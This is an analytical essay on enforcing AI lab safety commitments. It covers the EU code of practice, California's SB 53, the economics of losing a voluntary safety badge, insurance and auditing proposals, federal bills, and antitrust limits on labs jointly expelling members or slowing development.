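The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are mandatory. A lab that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with those duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lab that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. It also doesn't get the "increased trust" that the Commission offers signatories.

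Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the EU code offers a benefit that only signatories receive. The benefit is fairly small, because a lab that lost it would face extra work and scrutiny but would not be barred from the European market. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and remains subject to the same law as the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

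A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the European Commission has not published a procedure for expelling one. The list of signatories has nevertheless shrunk. Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign. In April 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories. The Commission's list of 1 August, the day before enforcement began, had 21. Eight small firms were no longer on it, and one had joined. The Commission still listed the same 21 in September.

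None of the eight firms that left the list was a frontier lab, and the Commission's page doesn't explain why they left. They may have withdrawn to avoid being watched by a regulator, or the Commission may have removed them while tidying up a list that included firms with no general-purpose model of their own. As with FSC's terminated certificates, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm was punished or resigned.

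The Commission also announced that it would treat new signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them instead of accusing them of a breach. This leniency was reasonable in August 2025, three weeks after the code appeared, but it is less justified now that the AI Office can fine a lab that fails to meet the underlying duties.

### How a published framework becomes binding

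Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. If the developer breaks a promise in the framework, the attorney general can seek a fine even if nobody was harmed. The developer may change the framework, but it must justify any important change and publish it within 30 days. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about whether it is following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

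This rule doesn't cover every published promise. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, that it handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". A promise made only in the voluntary policy is therefore harder to enforce than one also made in Anthropic's compliance document. A customer who reads both has to work out which promises a court could enforce.

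In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its framework had been ambiguous on this point. If the framework were purely voluntary, OpenAI could have clarified the wording and faced no penalty, but under SB 53 it could owe the state money, depending on how that wording is interpreted.

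A lab that breaks a safety commitment can also face action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle act against a lab that advertised safety tests it never ran, as it did against TRUSTe for skipping rechecks. A customer can write a lab's framework into a contract and sue if the lab departs from it. In Europe, the code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, which can then compare the lab's conduct with the framework.

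Because labs risk fines under SB 53 for breaking their safety promises, the law makes existing promises more credible but also gives labs a reason to promise less. The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the company. A lab can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising only to "consider" outside advice, which it can hardly fail to do, instead of promising not to release a model until outside testers approve it.

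The latest frameworks are consistent with this, although competition would have pushed the labs in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that five American labs had published fuller documents as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

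## Could the threat of exclusion hold a frontier lab to a costly safety standard?

No frontier lab appears to have lost a safety badge, so nobody can measure what the loss would cost one. The formula for the enforceable cost can still show how valuable the badge would have to be to enforce a given standard. The threat of losing a voluntary badge might lead a lab to pay for safety tests and security staff, but it would rarely stop the lab from releasing a model that it expected to earn billions. To prevent such a release, large buyers, insurers or a government would have to make the badge a condition of doing business.

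### What the badge would have to be worth

Suppose a safety standard costs a lab $1 billion a year. If the lab ignores the standard, it has a 10% chance each year of permanently losing the badge, and it values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's. It will comply only if the badge earns it at least $2.1 billion a year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. For a company of that size, the badge would have to be worth about 4% of revenue.

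Only the revenue figure is real, and the others are illustrative. The table shows how the answer changes with the chance of losing the badge. The impatient lab values next year's money at 70% of this year's.

| Yearly chance that a cheating lab loses the badge | Badge value needed, patient lab | Badge value needed, impatient lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.6 billion (13% of revenue) | $22.4 billion (45%) |
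| 10% | $2.1 billion (4%) | $5.3 billion (11%) |
| 50% | $1.2 billion (2%) | $1.9 billion (4%) |

Untrustworthy websites had about a 1% chance each year of losing the TRUSTe privacy seal. If a safety scheme were that lax, its badge would have to earn even a patient lab $12 billion a year for the threat of losing it to keep the lab compliant.

It is hard to say how patient the labs are. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. This might make it care more about next quarter's sales than about its reputation in 2030. But it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three more years at that rate.

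The badge is worth only the profit on the sales it protects. If half of what customers pay goes to the cost of serving them, the badge has to protect about $4.2 billion of sales, or 8% of OpenAI's total, to be worth $2.1 billion.

Business customers are the most likely to pay for the standard. Forlini describes especially strong competition for them, and a company that can move its work from one lab to another can insist on a certificate, as IOI's customers did with palm oil. However, these customers mostly want protection for themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its clients' data, but it gains almost nothing extra if the lab also stops a stranger from using the model to design a virus, because everyone shares that benefit whether or not they pay for it. A scheme could require both protections, so that the bank has to pay for the second to get the first, but a rival badge that covered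 only data security would be cheaper and suit the bank just as well.

Investors are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027, so researchers will be able to see how share prices respond when a lab drops a promise. The studies of ethical share indices suggest the response will be small.

### When the standard requires a delay

A rule that a lab must hold back a dangerous model is harder to enforce than a yearly testing budget, because the cost comes all at once. Take the patient lab with a badge worth $2.1 billion a year and a standard that costs $1 billion a year. It gains $1.1 billion a year from complying, and its gains from next year onwards are worth about $10 billion today. It will give up at most that much to keep the badge, even if releasing the model early would certainly mean losing the badge for good. If the scheme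 expels only half of the labs that release early, that limit falls to $5 billion, and if it expels one in ten, to $1 billion. Even certain expulsion deters much less if the lab can return after a year, because the lab then loses only about $1 billion.

OpenAI's recent results give a rough idea of what a delay might cost. Forlini reports that its revenue was about 20% below its expectations, partly because customers disliked its latest model, GPT-6.2. The shortfall comes to about $12.5 billion a year. A disappointing model is different from a late one, but either way customers can get something better elsewhere. If a delay cost a lab half that much in sales for one year, and half of those sales would have been profit, the lab would lose about $3 billion in profit. It would then wait only if the chance of permanent expulsion were above roughly 30%.

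A lab cannot hide a release, but the scheme would still have to prove that the model was too dangerous to release, and then expel one of its largest members over a disputed test result.

A lab may also believe that the next model will settle the competition for good, which leaves it little reason to care what the badge would earn in later years. Students in the expulsion experiments similarly stopped contributing in the last round. But each lab loses much less from a delay if its rivals wait too, because its customers have nowhere better to go. Labs therefore make their promises conditional on one another's, which brings them into conflict with antitrust law.

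### How AI differs from chemicals and timber

Journalists follow all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, whereas the public had never heard of most of Responsible Care's roughly 160 members. Outsiders can also test a model once a lab has released it, while a shopper cannot tell from a floorboard how the forest it came from was managed. Breaches should therefore be discovered more often, at least those that show up in released models.

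When an industry has few firms, each also has more reason to protect its reputation. If six equally large labs share a reputation, each gets a sixth of the benefit from improving it, compared with less than 1% in an industry of 160 equal firms. The nuclear companies show how strongly this interest can motivate firms, although an insurer and a regulator also backed them.

Labs depend on staff who can easily find work elsewhere and who often have strong views on safety. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If losing a badge meant that a lab had to pay 1,000 researchers an extra $1 million a year each to stay, the badge would be worth at least $1 billion a year to the lab. But staff usually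 know how careful their employer is without a badge, and many own shares that gain from a successful release. OpenAI lost the leaders of a safety team in 2024 and still did not restore the promise it had made to them.

The signatories of the July statement also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A timber company that leaves old trees standing loses the price of the trees, while a lab that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival and the money to train its next model. The rival may not belong to the scheme, since DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code.

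Safety is also harder to measure in AI. American chemical plants report their releases in pounds, and a forest auditor can count stumps beside a stream. Developers have no agreed unit for the danger of a model, and a test shows only what the model did under that test's conditions. This matters because schemes such as the chemical distributors' seldom expel members over results that the member can dispute. An AI scheme would probably do the same, so a lab that let auditors in and produced its documents could keep its badge whatever the auditors thought of its models.

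Finally, the harm may come before anyone can withdraw the badge. If a lab publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, expelling the lab won't bring them back. The penalty of exclusion also can't exceed the value of the badge, however large the harm. A badge that earns $2.1 billion a year has a present value of about $21 billion, so a lab that risked a $100 billion disaster would lose at most about a fifth of that amount by being expelled. Courts could make the lab pay more, if it had the money.

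### Do voluntary standards lead to law or delay it?

People who defend voluntary standards often see them as drafts of later laws. Von Knebel gives an example from the chemical industry in *Responsible Care & Security Code*. After the September 11 attacks, the American association added a Security Code to Responsible Care. The code sorted plants into four risk tiers, called for stronger precautions in the higher tiers, and had companies assess each site's vulnerability to theft or attack. The federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards later adopted the tiers and the assessments, and Von Knebel concludes that the code paved the way for them.

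In the case of AI, the argument is that a government with few specialists cannot write good rules for a technology nobody has yet tried to regulate. Labs that test their models for dangerous abilities learn which tests work, and a legislature can then make the useful ones compulsory. GovAI thinks the labs' safety frameworks helped legislators in this way in California, New York and the European Union. The chemical example is weaker than it looks, because the attacks of 2001 would probably have led to a security law even without the code. The federal programme was also fragile, since Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023.

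King and Lenox concluded from their study of Responsible Care that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. If they are right, a badge helps mainly by giving buyers, insurers and governments something simple to require, as ISO 14001 did for Ford. The best evidence against their conclusion is that Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents, but preventing accidents also saved chemical companies money. Likewise, a lab may fix a fault that annoys its customers without outside pressure, but it needs that pressure to delay a model they are waiting for.

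A third view, best known from the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, is that firms regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. Their *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) models firms that act before consumers decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying. For example, suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and getting it passed would cost the public 40. The public would campaign for the law and gain 60 overall. But if firms first voluntarily take measures worth 61 to the public, the law would add only 39, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign and the law isn't passed.

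Both sides gain in this example, since the public gets 61 instead of 60 and the firms avoid a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, once the money saved on lobbying is included. They also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of a law prompted the cuts.

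The result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If a badge leads people to believe the measures are worth 61 when they are worth 10, they will not campaign and will end up 50 worse off than if they had campaigned. This is the serious version of the objection that voluntary badges give false assurance, and it is strongest where outsiders cannot measure safety.

A weak law can have the same effect. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation while interest in the subject is high.

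Voluntary commitments have not prevented AI laws so far. Within about three years of the White House commitments, California and the European Union had binding rules in force and New York had passed its own. The commitments may still have made those laws milder. California's law lets labs write most of the standards, which suits companies that already had frameworks. On balance, the evidence fits King and Lenox's view best where safety is expensive. Whether a voluntary scheme leads to a good law or delays one probably depends on how much it reveals about what its members do.

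### Attaching consequences to a badge

A purchasing rule would be the quickest way to raise the badge's value. On the figures above, for the threat of exclusion to work on a lab with OpenAI's revenue, buyers who require the badge would have to account for about 8% of its sales. Government purchases could make up part of that share, and large companies could copy the government's rule. The US government already attaches conditions to the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and political neutrality.

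A rule that governments buy only certified models would not be credible until at least two labs held the badge, since a ministry that needs a model will not wait years for a certified one. Governments may also want labs to be less cautious, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic as a supplier.

Insurers can charge careless companies more if they can identify them. Von Knebel reports that some insurers cut chemical companies' environmental liability premiums by up to 30%, depending on how fully the companies had implemented Responsible Care. Discounts alone would not be enough to hold a frontier lab to a costly standard. For a 30% discount to make a badge worth $2.1 billion a year, the lab would have to be paying about $7 billion a year for insurance, or 14% of OpenAI's revenue.

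Compulsory insurance would be stronger, because an insurer could then stop a lab from operating by refusing to cover it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring AI developers to carry insurance and pay extra damages in cases that came close to catastrophe. Neither a lab nor its insurer can pay for the worst outcomes, so ordinary insurance doesn't give them enough reason to prevent those outcomes. The extra damages address this weakness. Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

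Another proposal is for governments to license the auditors. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A regulator that failed to do so would lose its licence. Every AI company would have to hire one, so none could avoid supervision by resigning. Competition should encourage regulators to find cheaper ways of making AI safe, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, since each company would choose and pay its own regulator. A possible remedy, based on the trial in Gujarat, is to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their checks.

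Such auditors would need to see far more than a published model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues call for outside auditors with secure access to labs' confidential information. They distinguish four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Buyers and insurers could ask for a particular level, which would tell them more than just that an audit took place.

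The American government has begun with something much looser, a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December they agreed on dates. Each is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

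Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have kept its promise. The hiring deadlines do make it easy to establish that a company has failed to hire an auditor, because anybody can ask in January whether it has one.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

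| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the labs |
| Main difference from the others | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Requires approval before a lab releases an advanced model | Sets binding standards, lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and makes labs liable for unintended harm to others |

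The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 already included independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size. It also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the original's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to it.

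Under any of these bills, a lab would risk losing the right to sell a model, which is worth far more than a badge. If a model earns a patient lab $10 billion a year in profit, a 10% yearly chance of losing permission to sell it would be enough to enforce safety measures costing up to $4.7 billion a year. The lab could opt out only by leaving the American market.

Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, the government would still rely on the findings of verification organisations. If labs choose and pay these organisations, regulators may receive reports as inaccurate as those in Gujarat under the old system. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government staff, but the government would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and they could earn much more at the labs they inspect.

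Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they see its timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The act has one Republican backer, and President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, so its prospects are uncertain even though Democrats take control of Congress in January.

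### When competitors expel a competitor

Until Congress acts, labs that want to discipline one another must comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, which can include a joint refusal to deal with a rival. Three Supreme Court cases show how far competitors may go in excluding one of their own.

In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections with two Texas securities firms run by Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that the exchange had broken antitrust law. Securities law gave the exchange some power to police its members' dealings with outsiders, but that power did not excuse punishing Silver without telling him the charges or letting him answer them.

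*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave associations more freedom to expel members. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but no longer received a share of the profits. The court held that judges should automatically condemn such an expulsion only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Otherwise, they should weigh the expulsion's actual effects on competition.

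These cases create a difficulty for any safety club of AI labs. A court will probably accept an expulsion that only deprives a lab of some workshops and shared research, but the lab has little reason to fear it. Expulsion that would ruin the lab deters breaches but also gives a court the most reason to intervene. For example, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, signed the White House accord. If the signatories agreed that Nvidia would stop selling chips to a lab that broke its promises, the sanction would be devastating, but the agreement would be close to a textbook illegal boycott.

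The third case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned the writing of standards. Many American states turn the National Electrical Code, a private association's safety standard, into law. When the association considered allowing plastic conduit for electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The court refused to treat this as protected lobbying of the government, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

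AI labs that write a common standard could face the same accusation. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that critics already see the large labs' calls for regulation as partly an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. A scheme would be safer and more credible if people without a stake in any lab wrote the rules and decided on expulsions after a fair hearing. Each customer could then decide for itself whether to require the badge, since a purchasing rule that a bank adopts on its own is not an agreement between competitors.

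### The lawsuit over slowing down

An agreement to delay new models raises a harder legal question than expulsion does, because it directly limits what competitors offer their customers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

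On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in California. They allege an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

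Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs seek three times their losses and an order to stop the conduct. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not accuse the companies of inventing their fears about safety. Huamani adds that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, not to a company doing so by itself.

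To win, the plaintiffs must show that the executives did more than express similar opinions. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, and none of the statements specifies who would delay what, or for how long. The complaint's stronger point is that an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but talking about safety tests is different from agreeing to delay model releases.

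The case may discourage cooperation whatever the outcome. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could start without one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. A cautious lawyer might now advise a lab against even asking whether a joint safety measure is legal.

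### Would an exemption help?

Congress could remove some of this risk. Mills reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption in July 2026 for labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to attach an exemption to a defence bill. Labs that jointly expelled a member or agreed on a delay would need a broader exemption than one for sharing information. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

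The administration's phrase means that the companies are trying to protect themselves from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the labs. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse.

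Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a formal exemption, but many would welcome government guidance. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

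Antitrust guidance seems the better choice for common tests, shared warnings and expulsions that follow a fair hearing, because existing law already tolerates much of this. It would do less to protect a joint delay, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. One of the experts also doubted that courts and agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, given the ruling in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States.

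Congress has solved a similar problem for stockbrokers. Most American firms that trade securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private association that can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the association's rules and reviews its penalties, so an expelled firm gets the hearing that Silver never got. An AI association on this model could discipline labs without relying on their competitors to judge them. But membership would have to be compulsory, so labs could no longer escape a penalty by giving up the badge.
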